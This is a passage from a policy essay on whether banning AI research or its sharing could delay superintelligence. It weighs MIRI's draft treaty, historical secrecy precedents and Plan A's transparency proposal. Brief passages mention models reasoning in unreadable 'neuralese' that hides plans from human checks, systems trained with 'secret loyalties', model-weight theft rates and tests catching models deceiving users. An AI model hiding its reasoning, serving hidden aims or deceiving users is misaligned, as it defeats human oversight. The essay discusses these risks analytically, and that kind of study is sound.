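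The most extreme limit would be to dissolve the labs and forbid anyone to pay AI researchers. To slow research tenfold, this would have to remove 90 percent of researchers if p is 1, or 99 percent if p is 0.5. Total silence made the five-step chain with ten groups take 4.4 times as long, and matching that would mean removing 77 percent of researchers if p is 1, or 95 percent if p is 0.5. Formulas based on ordinary changes in staff may not hold for cuts this large. A handful of people without chips or money might make no progress on some problems, while theorists might carry on much as before.

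Like a limit on compute, a large enough cut in people and money would delay even the last breakthrough. But it would have to apply in every country with capable researchers. The commenter concedes that when the US government stops AI findings from reaching foreign powers, those powers have more reason to invest in their own research. If one country closed its labs while others kept theirs open, foreign powers would have the same incentive, and they could also hire the thousands of researchers who had lost their jobs.

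## Could a ban on sharing AI research be enforced?

If only one country banned AI research, researchers could carry on elsewhere, so the most detailed proposal for a ban is a treaty. In November 2025, the Technical Governance Team at MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, published a draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that nearly all other countries would eventually join. The team admits that the political will for this doesn't exist yet. MIRI's *Summary* describes a gradual path that would start with the two countries tracking their own AI chips and research.

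Under the draft, governments would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. Other runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would not need approval. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴.

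### What researchers could no longer do

Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of research:

1. Better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its abilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute it needs.
2. Ways to train AI on scattered machines outside monitored facilities, or to evade the limits on training.
3. Advances in manufacturing AI chips.
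4. Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The restrictions apply to every approach to AI, including ones that don't use machine learning. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, remains legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

Under the draft, an international office called the Research Controls division would classify restricted research as controlled or banned. Controlled research could continue, but governments would have to monitor it and let the division review it. Governments would have to stop banned research altogether. They could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it, provide chips for it, or help people collaborate on it. The list is long because a project may cross borders. For example, a company in one country might hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and each government would be responsible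 for its part.

This goes further than the LessWrong commenter's proposed penalties for sharing, because it also forbids the research itself, even if the results are kept secret. In the chain model, such a ban both lowers the discovery rate and lengthens the sharing lag, so it could delay even the last breakthrough if people obeyed it.

### Why Scher and colleagues don't rely on compute limits alone

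Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they think limits on compute would fail without such restrictions. They assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then train a model with that ability without approval. Home computers would eventually be powerful enough to do the training. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor them, and think it would be wrong to try.

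Progress may also come in jumps. The transformer advanced AI by about as much as two years of ordinary progress, and a similar jump could undermine the treaty with little warning. A new way of building AI might need so little compute that limits on chips would have no effect on it.

The threefold rate may be too high for a world with capped training runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate progress in small-scale training at about 1.5-fold a year, and at that rate the fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP would take more than eleven years. But a sudden jump would still be a danger. Limits on compute would not have stopped anyone from inventing the transformer, because the experiments in the transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 250 times less than a run that would need approval.

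### How inspectors would find banned research

Research is harder to inspect than chips, so Article IX concentrates on the people who might do restricted work. Each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explains the rules and punishes violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted topics, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in risky organisations, such as former AI labs.

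Inspecting permitted training runs would provide another check. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show inspectors the code and data, and use only methods from an approved list. An unfamiliar method in the code would suggest that someone had done banned research. These inspections would catch careless developers, but not those who trained models in secret without seeking approval.

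The draft therefore relies heavily on whistleblowers. Governments would have to protect them from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum, and confidentiality agreements couldn't prevent them from reporting a violation. A credible report could lead to an inspection of the suspected site within 24 hours. Until then, officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site, but they couldn't stop someone inside from deleting research notes. Each inspection would also need the consent of every member of the Executive Council. At first the only members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would alarm the other side, which could use its own spies and satellites to investigate. The draft permits cyberattacks and military strikes, as a last resort, on projects trying to build superintelligence.

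Scher and colleagues consider it practical to track researchers because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They added up the contributors listed for six models, including 470 for GPT-5 and 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, and got 2,708. Anthropic and xAI don't publish enough detail, so the team rounded the total up to about 5,000. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The estimate of 5,000 now looks too low, since Zeki Data tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies, but 20,900 is still within the range Scher and colleagues gave.

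The estimate depends on AI research continuing to need large teams and many chips. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work on a different paradigm, and that intelligence agencies might not notice them.

### The physicists' pact

Physicists tried to keep a dangerous discovery secret in 1939, before any government asked them to. In January they learned that a neutron can split a uranium atom. If the split released more neutrons, those could split more atoms, and this chain reaction might power a bomb. Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, responded "Nuts!" to the idea, according to the historian Spencer Weart in *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

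On 2 February Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that a cable would follow if the Americans agreed on a plan. No cable had come by March, when Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilárd had independently found the same thing but held their papers back. At the end of March, Szilárd's friends cabled a proposal. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and Niels Bohr agreed to support the plan, although Bohr doubted that it would work.

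Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and he didn't expect everyone to keep a pact that seemed to come from two little-known refugees. If competitors published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He had also seen a mistaken news report that Americans had already announced his result. Columbia then abandoned the pact, which had held back a few papers for about three weeks. On 22 April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

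The second attempt worked. In the spring of 1940 Szilárd persuaded several American colleagues to withhold papers, including one by Louis Turner that unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb, through the element later named plutonium. In June, however, the journal Physical Review printed the first step of that route, because the physicists who submitted it had not seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped settle the argument in favor of secrecy. The physicist Gregory Breit had already begun asking journal editors to send him doubtful papers for review, and within weeks his committee controlled everything American scientists published on fission. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Henry Smyth's 1945 official history, the arrangement was entirely voluntary and very successful. It was still nominally in force after five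 years, although by then most physicists had joined the war effort and had few papers to submit.

Breit had advantages that someone censoring AI research would lack. France was collapsing under the German invasion, so few physicists needed persuading, and nearly all important American physics papers went through one journal. AI researchers post their papers online themselves, and they wrote about 919,000 in 2025.

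### What did the secrecy achieve?

A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, and they kept the result secret. German physicists later measured much higher absorption and rejected graphite, a form of carbon. They chose heavy water instead but never obtained enough. Weart therefore suggests that publishing Fermi's result might have changed the course of the war.

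*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) disputes this. Using modern data, it calculates that the German graphite contained impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, compared with 1.4 to 3.4 in the American samples. Walther Bothe, whom many accounts blame for a botched experiment, was therefore right that German graphite was unsuitable. The Americans nearly reached the same conclusion. According to EPJ, a physics publisher, tests in January 1941 discouraged Fermi as well as Bothe, and the Americans succeeded because they found a purer raw material in Pennsylvania later that year.

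The Germans could still have learned from Fermi's result that it was worth looking for purer graphite. But their imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, had ended in January 1940. Keeping the result secret probably set Germany back less than Weart thought, because the Germans also lacked the material to use it.

### Secrets that anyone can create

After the war, the United States replaced voluntary secrecy with law. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, unless the government releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Even a private citizen who works it out from library books may not publish it. Scher and colleagues cite this law as a precedent for the restrictions they propose.

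Many of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb thought there was "no secret to be kept", as Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts. In autumn 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to show how much outsiders could learn, starting from the government's published report and filling in missing details themselves. The Soviet Union, helped by spies in the American project, tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

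The key idea behind the hydrogen bomb stayed secret from the public for much longer. American scientists found it in 1951, and by 1968 the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested hydrogen bombs, but no detailed public account appeared until 1979. That year the journalist Howard Morland wrote one for *The Progressive* magazine. On 9 March a federal judge, Robert Warren, blocked publication. He admitted that wrongly blocking the article would infringe the right to free speech, but thought that wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", as *U.S. v. The Progressive* quotes him.

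The restraint lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen that revealed the main principles. The government dropped its case the next day, according to a press report from the time, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*. Morland's article came out in the November issue.

The law kept hydrogen bomb designs out of print for 28 years, but four other countries still built the bomb, so it is a poor precedent for a treaty meant to stop every country. A state that wanted a hydrogen bomb could hire its own physicists, and most of the delay came from getting the materials and building the factories.

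### Patents and codes

The US can still issue secrecy orders in peacetime, like the wartime ones that hid some inventions for years. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, agencies can forbid an inventor to disclose or use an invention in a patent application if disclosing it would threaten national security. An order lasts a year, but the government can keep renewing it, and thousands are in force. The orders work partly because inventors have to submit their inventions to the government to get a patent. An AI researcher who posts a paper online without applying for a patent gives officials no chance to review it first.

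Public protest has also defeated such orders. In 1978 the government imposed one on a coding device invented by George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, and another on a voice scrambler invented by a group in Seattle. It lifted both within months.

Export law gave the government a second way to control cryptography. Until 1996 the government treated strong encryption as a military good, which nobody could send abroad without a licence. In 1977, a year after American academics published the idea of public-key cryptography, a National Security Agency employee warned an engineering society that such publications might be illegal, but researchers kept publishing. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, and copies soon spread around the world. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. Supporters also printed the program's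 source code as a book, because books were exempt from the export rules.

The rules did restrain companies. Throughout the 1990s, large American software firms sold foreign customers deliberately weakened encryption. These firms had offices, shareholders and government contracts to lose, as AI companies do now.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu much as humans do, so the results might have helped someone start a pandemic. In December a US government advisory board asked the journals Science and Nature to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work, but it had no power to compel them.

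The journals waited while officials looked, without success, for a workable way to give the full papers only to scientists who needed them. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, and both papers appeared by the end of June. The dispute had delayed them by about half a year. The Dutch government also used export law to make Fouchier get a licence before he sent his final version to Science. He applied under protest and got it.

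The experiments were halted for longer than the papers were delayed. In January 2012, leading flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. The US government also stopped funding similar experiments from 2014 to 2017. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start by restricting funding and publication in AI too, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. But AI companies don't depend on government grants.

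### Would 99.9 percent of people obey?

Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a ban on publishing would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they concede that no law can stop scientists from thinking in private, and that some might set up an underground network to share results. They expect police and intelligence agencies to deal with those who disobey, as those agencies would with people who enriched uranium in their garages.

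They offer no data for the figure, and its meaning depends on who counts as "people". Most people would never publish an AI algorithm anyway. What matters is how many capable researchers would ignore the law:

| Group | Approximate size, according to Scher and colleagues | People left if 0.1 percent disobey |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | 5 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 | 70 |
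| Users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | 8 million | 8,000 |

Five people without a lab would get little done on today's frontier models, but eight thousand amateurs might advance the field if the next paradigm needs only small experiments. The people most motivated to continue would also be the most likely to disobey a ban. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some people in the AI industry openly say humanity should give way to AI, and these people would have the strongest motive to continue.

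The estimate doesn't have to be accurate for a ban on doing research to have a large effect. In Jones's formula, with p = 0.5, research would continue at 3 percent of its former pace if 99.9 percent of researchers stopped, and at 10 percent if 99 percent did. With p = 0.2, it would still continue at 25 percent of its former pace even if 99.9 percent stopped. (These are extreme extrapolations, and they leave out the chips and money that illegal researchers would also lose.)

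A ban on sharing is easier to defeat, because one person can leak a secret. Hansen's letter was enough to end the Progressive case. One programmer, Alexandra Elbakyan, has run the website Sci-Hub since 2011 despite court judgments against her. The site has illegally copied tens of millions of scientific papers. An anonymous AI paper could spread the same way, but its author would not get the credit, job or prize that researchers usually publish for.

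The comparison with uranium is also misleading. Inspectors can look for uranium's radiation and the special equipment needed to enrich it, but testing an AI idea on a small model takes only the chips people use to play video games.

Governments could also pay researchers to stay within the law. In 1940 Szilárd suggested extra pay for young physicists who stopped publishing before they had established a reputation. Scher and colleagues mention a centre set up in 1994 that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. AI researchers would cost more, since AI labs pay them far more than the Soviet Union paid its physicists.

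### Deciding what is illegal

A law has to tell researchers what they may not do, but they often can't predict what an idea will be useful for. The transformer came out of work on machine translation, which looks like an application the law would permit. The researchers who published the first step towards plutonium in 1940 missed the military significance of their result. Improvements that depend on scale are especially hard to classify because they may look unimportant in small experiments.

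Scher and colleagues leave such cases to the Research Controls division, which would answer researchers' questions and update the boundaries as the field changed. A US agency already makes similar decisions about nuclear secrets. People who made a banned discovery by accident could report it to the division through a secure channel. But every member country has a representative there, so reporting a breakthrough might reveal it to many governments.

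American law would be another obstacle. Courts are very reluctant to let the government block a publication in advance, and Warren thought he was the first judge to allow it in this way. No higher court ruled on his decision, so nobody knows whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional. The case also concerned instructions for a weapon, whereas an AI paper usually consists of mathematics and code with many harmless uses. Experts disagree about how dangerous the next advance would be.

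Code may have its own constitutional protection. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the export rules on encryption, and a federal judge ruled that source code is speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules. Today's export controls largely exempt openly published research. The government would find it easier to attach conditions to grants and contracts than to ban sharing outright, as it does with scientists at its weapons laboratories, but those conditions would not cover independent researchers.

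Even a lawful ban would come too late for what researchers have already published. Anyone can read the transformer paper, and many people have saved copies of open-weight models. The ban could affect only further research. Scher and colleagues accept that much of AI development happens in public, but they expect legal restrictions to "dramatically hamper" anyone who tried to continue illegally.

### Secret state programmes and AI researchers

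A government could sign the treaty and break it. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions but learned the programme's true size only when senior scientists defected, beginning in 1989. The convention had no inspectors, whereas the treaty Scher and colleagues propose would. Their emphasis on whistleblowers also fits this case, since defectors revealed what satellites had not. But the defections came more than fifteen years after the Soviet Union joined the convention, and a secret AI programme might need far less time than that.

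A programme whose researchers were AI systems would also have fewer people who could defect. Officials would have to monitor the chips the systems run on, because they can't interview an AI system's former colleagues, follow its career or threaten it with prison. The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s without supervision. If a group used them to run a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 at a tenth of the chips' full speed, the model would produce about 1.8 billion tokens a day. If a day's research took 500,000 tokens, that would be equivalent to about 3,700 researchers, although they would have no chips left for experiments. V3 is not good enough to replace human researchers, but a later open-weight model of similar size might be.

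When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they judged that existing AI systems would not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so it was reasonable to concentrate on training and let people keep using the models they had. That assumption is less safe now that Anthropic reports that its models complete about a quarter of its research and development under high-level supervision. Scher and colleagues had warned that monitoring how people use AI would become harder the longer governments waited, and might eventually become impossible.

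## Would restricting research make AI safer?

Slower progress makes AI safer only if somebody uses the extra time to reduce the danger. Most people who favor a delay want more time for *alignment* research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Nobody yet knows how to do this for a system much smarter than its developers. If alignment needs ten more years of work and superintelligence is five years away, a six-year delay could be enough, but a one-year delay probably wouldn't be.

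Secrecy could also reduce the number of people able to build a dangerous system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group with a certain method has a 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The yearly risk is about 2 percent if two governments have the method and about 63 percent if 100 independent groups have it. The number of groups would matter even more if Steven Byrnes is right that tens of thousands of actors could use a new paradigm.

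The LessWrong commenter who wants penalties for sharing thinks that if the big labs carry on roughly as they have, there is a 98 percent chance that humans will go extinct or lose any real control over the future. At those odds, almost any delay is worth having, even without a plan for using it. The commenter hopes that somebody will "come up with some miracle" but admits to having no good guess about what it might be. Someone who put the chance at 5 percent would care much more about the downsides of delay.

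A long delay has dangers of its own. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of *AI 2040*, lists several in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The agreement behind the delay may collapse, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. A country may hide chips and train a dangerous system in secret. Chips and algorithms may improve until a university could train such a system. And the world would wait longer for AI's help with other threats, such as engineered pandemics. Alexander concludes that governments should get what they want from a delay within a decade or two.

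### Slow down, but publish everything

*AI 2040* recommends a mix of delay and openness, which it calls Plan A. The plan would also spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, said the plan's first principle is to "buy time" and its second is total research transparency.

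Under Plan A, the United States and China would cap how capable AI systems may be and raise the cap together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at systems about as able as the best human experts. These systems would then work on alignment inside guarded data centres. The delay would give alignment research more workers as well as more time, which is one reason Plan A doesn't propose stopping AI development altogether.

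Under total research transparency, the algorithms, code and documentation of every frontier project would become public almost immediately. Labs would do their research in special data centres, where anyone could buy computing time and run experiments with the same access as the lab's own staff. The models' parameters and much of the training data would stay inside the centres. To make the parameters hard to steal, each centre would send out only about one megabyte per second, and a public database would keep a copy of everything it sent.

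At that rate, a thief could copy out a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, stored at one byte per parameter, in about eight days. Alexander says stealing a model over the network would take decades, but that is true only if future models are roughly a thousand times larger. The public copies would add some protection, because a thief would have to disguise a very large transfer.

The AI Futures Project compared this policy with three others and guessed how much algorithmic progress would leak under each:

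| Policy | Who learns about new methods | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | 67 percent |
| Filtered transparency | Staff and inspectors at a secure site, who can go home; others see edited reports | 47 percent |
| Algorithmic security | Staff and inspectors who can't leave the site or send messages | 14 percent |
| Ban on large-scale AI research | Nobody, because the research stops | Not applicable |

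The project's members call these guesses very rough and say they are not security experts. The figure for total transparency is below 100 percent because some progress, such as a huge dataset, doesn't spread easily. Almost half still leaks under filtered transparency because researchers can memorise an algorithm and take it home.

The LessWrong commenter's system would be closest to filtered transparency. Researchers would need a security clearance and would sign a statement that sharing what they know is a serious crime. Fear of prison might reduce leaks below 47 percent, but the estimates suggest that secrecy works well only when governments confine the researchers.

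The authors of *AI 2040* accept that openness would help secret projects. They recommend it because they worry more about governments regulating AI badly.

### Can openness slow research?

Schumpeter worried that openness discourages research, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors want to use that effect. If a lab can't keep a discovery to itself, it has less reason to race for one.

Their main example concerns how AI systems reason. Today's reasoning models mostly write out their steps in ordinary language, so people can check the text for dangerous plans. A lab might get better results by letting a model reason in strings of numbers that people can't read, which researchers call "neuralese". Many researchers would regret that change, but each lab has a reason to work on it in case a competitor does. With total transparency, a lab could see that nobody else was trying, and it would know that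 competitors would immediately get any advantage it found.

A hypothetical example shows how openness reduces the incentive to do research. If a method costs $100 million to find and earns its owner an extra $20 million a month until rivals have it, the research is profitable only if the owner keeps its lead for more than five months. If rivals can read the method at once and need a month to adopt it, the owner loses $80 million. But the best open-weight models already trail the leaders by only about four to seven months, so a method like this may barely be profitable today, and openness would remove only months of profit.

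Some research would be profitable even if everyone could copy it. If a lab spends $10 billion a year on compute, a method that cut this cost by 2 percent would save the lab $200 million a year, unless competition forced it to pass the savings on to customers. A critic on the Alignment Forum also thinks *AI 2040* overlooks the advantage of being first.

The commenter answers that most advances in AI came from researchers and labs that gave their knowledge away. Google kept paying for AI research after it published the transformer, so a firm can fund research without owning every result. But Google chose what to publish and could keep other work secret. The transformer experiments were also very cheap by today's standards, and a lab may be less willing to spend billions on findings it must give away.

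Programmers in the TopCoder contest did better with open code, even though they put in less effort. If AI labs behaved the same way, openness by itself would speed up AI progress. In Gan's model, openness slows the labs down, but only because they fear a catastrophe and are not racing each other.

Under Plan A, governments would combine openness with direct limits on algorithmic progress, and steer companies towards improving their models with more compute. Where new methods were unavoidable, regulators would prefer the ones that spread least easily. Plan A describes the weaker incentive to race as a second layer of defence, so the limits might still work even if that layer fails.

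### The argument on LessWrong

Kokotajlo had explained that Plan A mostly regulates what people do with giant computing clusters and requires the ideas to be public. The commenter proposed almost the reverse, with American and Chinese officials working in each other's labs and only researchers with clearances learning about advanced AI.

Another participant asked what would happen if those researchers discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence. Both governments would know the method, and each could secretly run many such systems. The agreement would survive only if each government feared losing control enough to refuse to use the method even if the other might be using it. The participant thought this possible but much harder to achieve than the original agreement.

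The commenter didn't explain how the governments could trust each other. The commenter replied that it would be better for two governments to have the method than for everyone to have it, but that there would still be a 95 percent chance of human extinction within three years. If so, secrecy helps mainly by delaying the discovery. Openness doesn't solve the problem either, since both governments could still cheat, and so could everyone else. *AI 2040* relies on governments preventing such a discovery.

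The commenter expected Kokotajlo to object that if the United States kept AI knowledge secret, China and other countries would invest more in their own research, and agreed that avoiding this reaction is "worth a lot". American restrictions on radar were meant to keep it from foreign powers, but the commenter cited them only to show that such rules can last. Letting Chinese officials into American labs would remove one of China's reasons for investing more, but India or France would still be outside the arrangement. Total transparency would give those countries the findings for free, but it would also help any government that wanted to run a secret project.

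One objection was that restrictions would make the public worse at judging the risks. The commenter replied that more information would probably not change many minds, because people who still see no serious risk have already failed to learn from 20 years of progress. The commenter thought the public mainly needs to understand enough to demand that the research stop.

The two also disagree about whether the labs can continue safely. According to Plan A, some steps in AI research are safe and others are not, so it is valuable for many people to examine each one. The commenter thinks the big labs will cause a disaster if they take any further steps, so carefully reviewing each step in public would be almost pointless. Both were somewhat open to the other position. The author said a stricter plan might be worth adopting if politicians supported it and someone found a way to limit its drawbacks.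 The commenter, who admitted to only skimming *AI 2040*, said it offered things to think about.

### Can outsiders judge the risks?

Secrecy limited what METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, could learn for a report on the risk that people lose control of AI. METR sent questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Each question had to be obviously connected to that risk, so METR couldn't simply ask the companies to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and public relations staff checked the answers, and the companies could black out whatever they chose.

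For months, only a small group at METR could discuss everything the companies had disclosed. When the members could talk to more people, they heard many considerations they had missed. A friend of one member compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints.

METR was working under ordinary commercial secrecy. A ban with criminal penalties could make such reviews even harder, unless it gave outside inspectors a right to see the research. Inspectors can find violations of known rules, but a small group is more likely than a large one to miss a danger that nobody has thought of.

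The public can learn some things about AI without reading about the methods behind it. People who use a model can see what it does, and a law could require labs to publish safety test results without making them reveal their training methods. The AI Futures Project recommends limiting the gap between the models companies use internally and the ones they release. Otherwise the public may be judging AI by systems the labs have already surpassed.

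Making every result public can also discourage safety testing, because a lab may avoid experiments that could make its models look dangerous. The AI Futures Project lists this as a drawback of total transparency and says a lab might be more willing to run such tests if only inspectors and other companies saw the results.

### Safety research needs sharing too

A ban that covered all AI research would slow alignment research as well. Suppose that superintelligence needs five more breakthroughs, that alignment needs ten, and that ten groups work on each at the discovery rate used earlier, 0.1 per year. The chain model gives these expected times:

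| Who shares findings | Superintelligence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5 years | 10 years |
| Nobody | 22 years | 57 years |
| Only alignment researchers | 22 years | 10 years |

In an example with invented numbers, superintelligence arrives five years before anyone knows how to align it if all researchers share their work. If nobody shares, the gap grows to 35 years, because alignment requires a longer chain of research and secrecy slows it by a larger factor. If only alignment researchers share, they finish 12 years before superintelligence arrives. The example illustrates how delaying AI by restricting alignment and capabilities research equally could make matters worse.

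The result depends on alignment needing more successive breakthroughs than superintelligence. If alignment needed five and superintelligence needed ten, a total ban would increase the time between solving alignment and building superintelligence. But the group that solved alignment might not be the one that built superintelligence, and the ban would prevent it from telling the builders how to make their system safe.

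Governments might therefore exempt safety research from a ban, but much of it also makes AI more capable. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, a critique of the plan in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls the boundary between safety and capabilities research thin and uses interpretability as an example. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's parameters do. Their findings could help someone detect a network's hidden goal or build a better network. Soares said in 2023 that he still supported interpretability research, but he encouraged researchers to keep private any findings that could significantly advance AI's capabilities.

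Safety researchers helped develop training on human feedback so that AI systems would do what people want, and the method later helped make ChatGPT successful. A censor in 2017 would have had good reason to exempt a paper on the method as safety research. Banning the paper might have delayed ChatGPT, but it would also have withheld a useful method from other alignment researchers.

An exemption would be easier to write for some findings than for others. A lab that publishes a test showing that a model deceives its users, or describes an accident or a failed safety measure, warns other labs without giving them much help in building a stronger model. A new training method that makes a model more obedient is much harder to classify, because an obedient model is also more useful. Anthropic already applies some version of this distinction when it decides what to publish. It is less clear that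 officials could apply it to labs with a financial reason to call everything safety research.

Safety researchers also need models to study, but most work outside the frontier labs and can't examine the newest ones in detail. Total transparency would let them buy computing time and run experiments on those models. The commenter cares less about this because the researchers they trust most, such as Byrnes, work on theory and need hardly any compute. If those researchers are right about how to solve alignment, a ban that exempted a few theorists could do little harm to safety research. But shutting outsiders out would waste much of the delay if progress depends on experiments with powerful models.

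### Races between developers

A lab with a long lead has time to be careful. If it is six months ahead and a safety test takes four months, it can run the test and still finish first. If openness has cut its lead to one month, it has to skip the test or lose the race. Bostrom therefore warned in 2017 that publishing science and source code could tighten competition around the time advanced AI arrives. The winner might then be whoever skipped every safety measure that slowed development or reduced performance. But he thought openness about safety measures was plausibly good.

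*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models such a race. Each team decides how many precautions to take, and precautions slow it down. The danger can grow with the number of teams and with how much they dislike the thought of a rival winning. It also grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. For example, a team that can see a rival just behind it has a reason to cut its precautions. Total transparency would reveal this kind of information.

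Bostrom's argument depends on the leader using its lead to work on safety. A lab with six spare months could instead use them to get further ahead, and its investors would probably want it to. In recent years the leading company has changed every few months, so secrecy has given no lab the long lead that Bostrom's careful developer would need. A strictly enforced ban might produce longer leads by stopping researchers from taking ideas to competitors.

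Long leads create a different danger, since whoever has the best AI may gain great economic and military power. A ban on sharing would tend to favour the largest labs, which depend least on outside research. A government that issued security clearances would also decide who could work on advanced AI, and it could exclude its critics. The AI Futures Project also worries about "secret loyalties", in which a company or government trains a widely used system to serve its own hidden aims. Total transparency would make this much harder to hide by leaving a public record of the training. Bostrom agreed that openness could make a small group less likely to monopolise AI's benefits.

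Plan A caps capabilities to avoid the dangerous race. A lab that is not allowed to exceed the cap gains little from skipping a safety test, even if its rivals are close behind. Bostrom's warning applies in full only if openness comes without an enforced cap, or if the cap later fails.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examines that failure. Under Plan A, software progress pauses from about 2030, but total compute grows 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the agreement then broke down, labs could resume software research with 10,000 times as much compute, and AI might improve far faster than it would have in 2030. The extra chips could help with safety, for example by running more AI systems that work on alignment. But if the agreement collapsed before that work succeeded, many labs with similar knowledge would start racing at once.

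A ban on communication would carry a similar risk if chip production continued. If a method that helps more at larger scale leaked after ten years of secrecy, it could bring a much larger jump than it would today. The ban would probably leave fewer labs close together in capability, but also fewer people who understood what the leader was doing. Limiting chips at the same time would reduce the risk of such a jump under either policy.

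### What each policy depends on

Much depends on how much compute it takes to build superintelligence. If it takes giant data centres, governments can let everyone read the research and still control who uses it. If it takes only modest hardware, publishing the method would let anyone with a few chips build it. New methods might also make existing open-weight models dangerous, and nobody can recall the copies people have already saved.

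The policies also require trust in different people. Secrecy leaves the important decisions to a few officials and companies, so it works best if they understand the danger and are willing to stop. Openness lets outsiders catch their mistakes, but it works only if governments keep enforcing the limits on compute and capabilities.

A government that is unsure whether to publish a finding could keep it secret at first, because it can publish the finding later but can't make people forget it. That is a good reason to withhold a method that might let a small group build superintelligence, but a weaker reason to withhold test results and accident reports, which could help people decide whether to continue developing AI while they can still stop.
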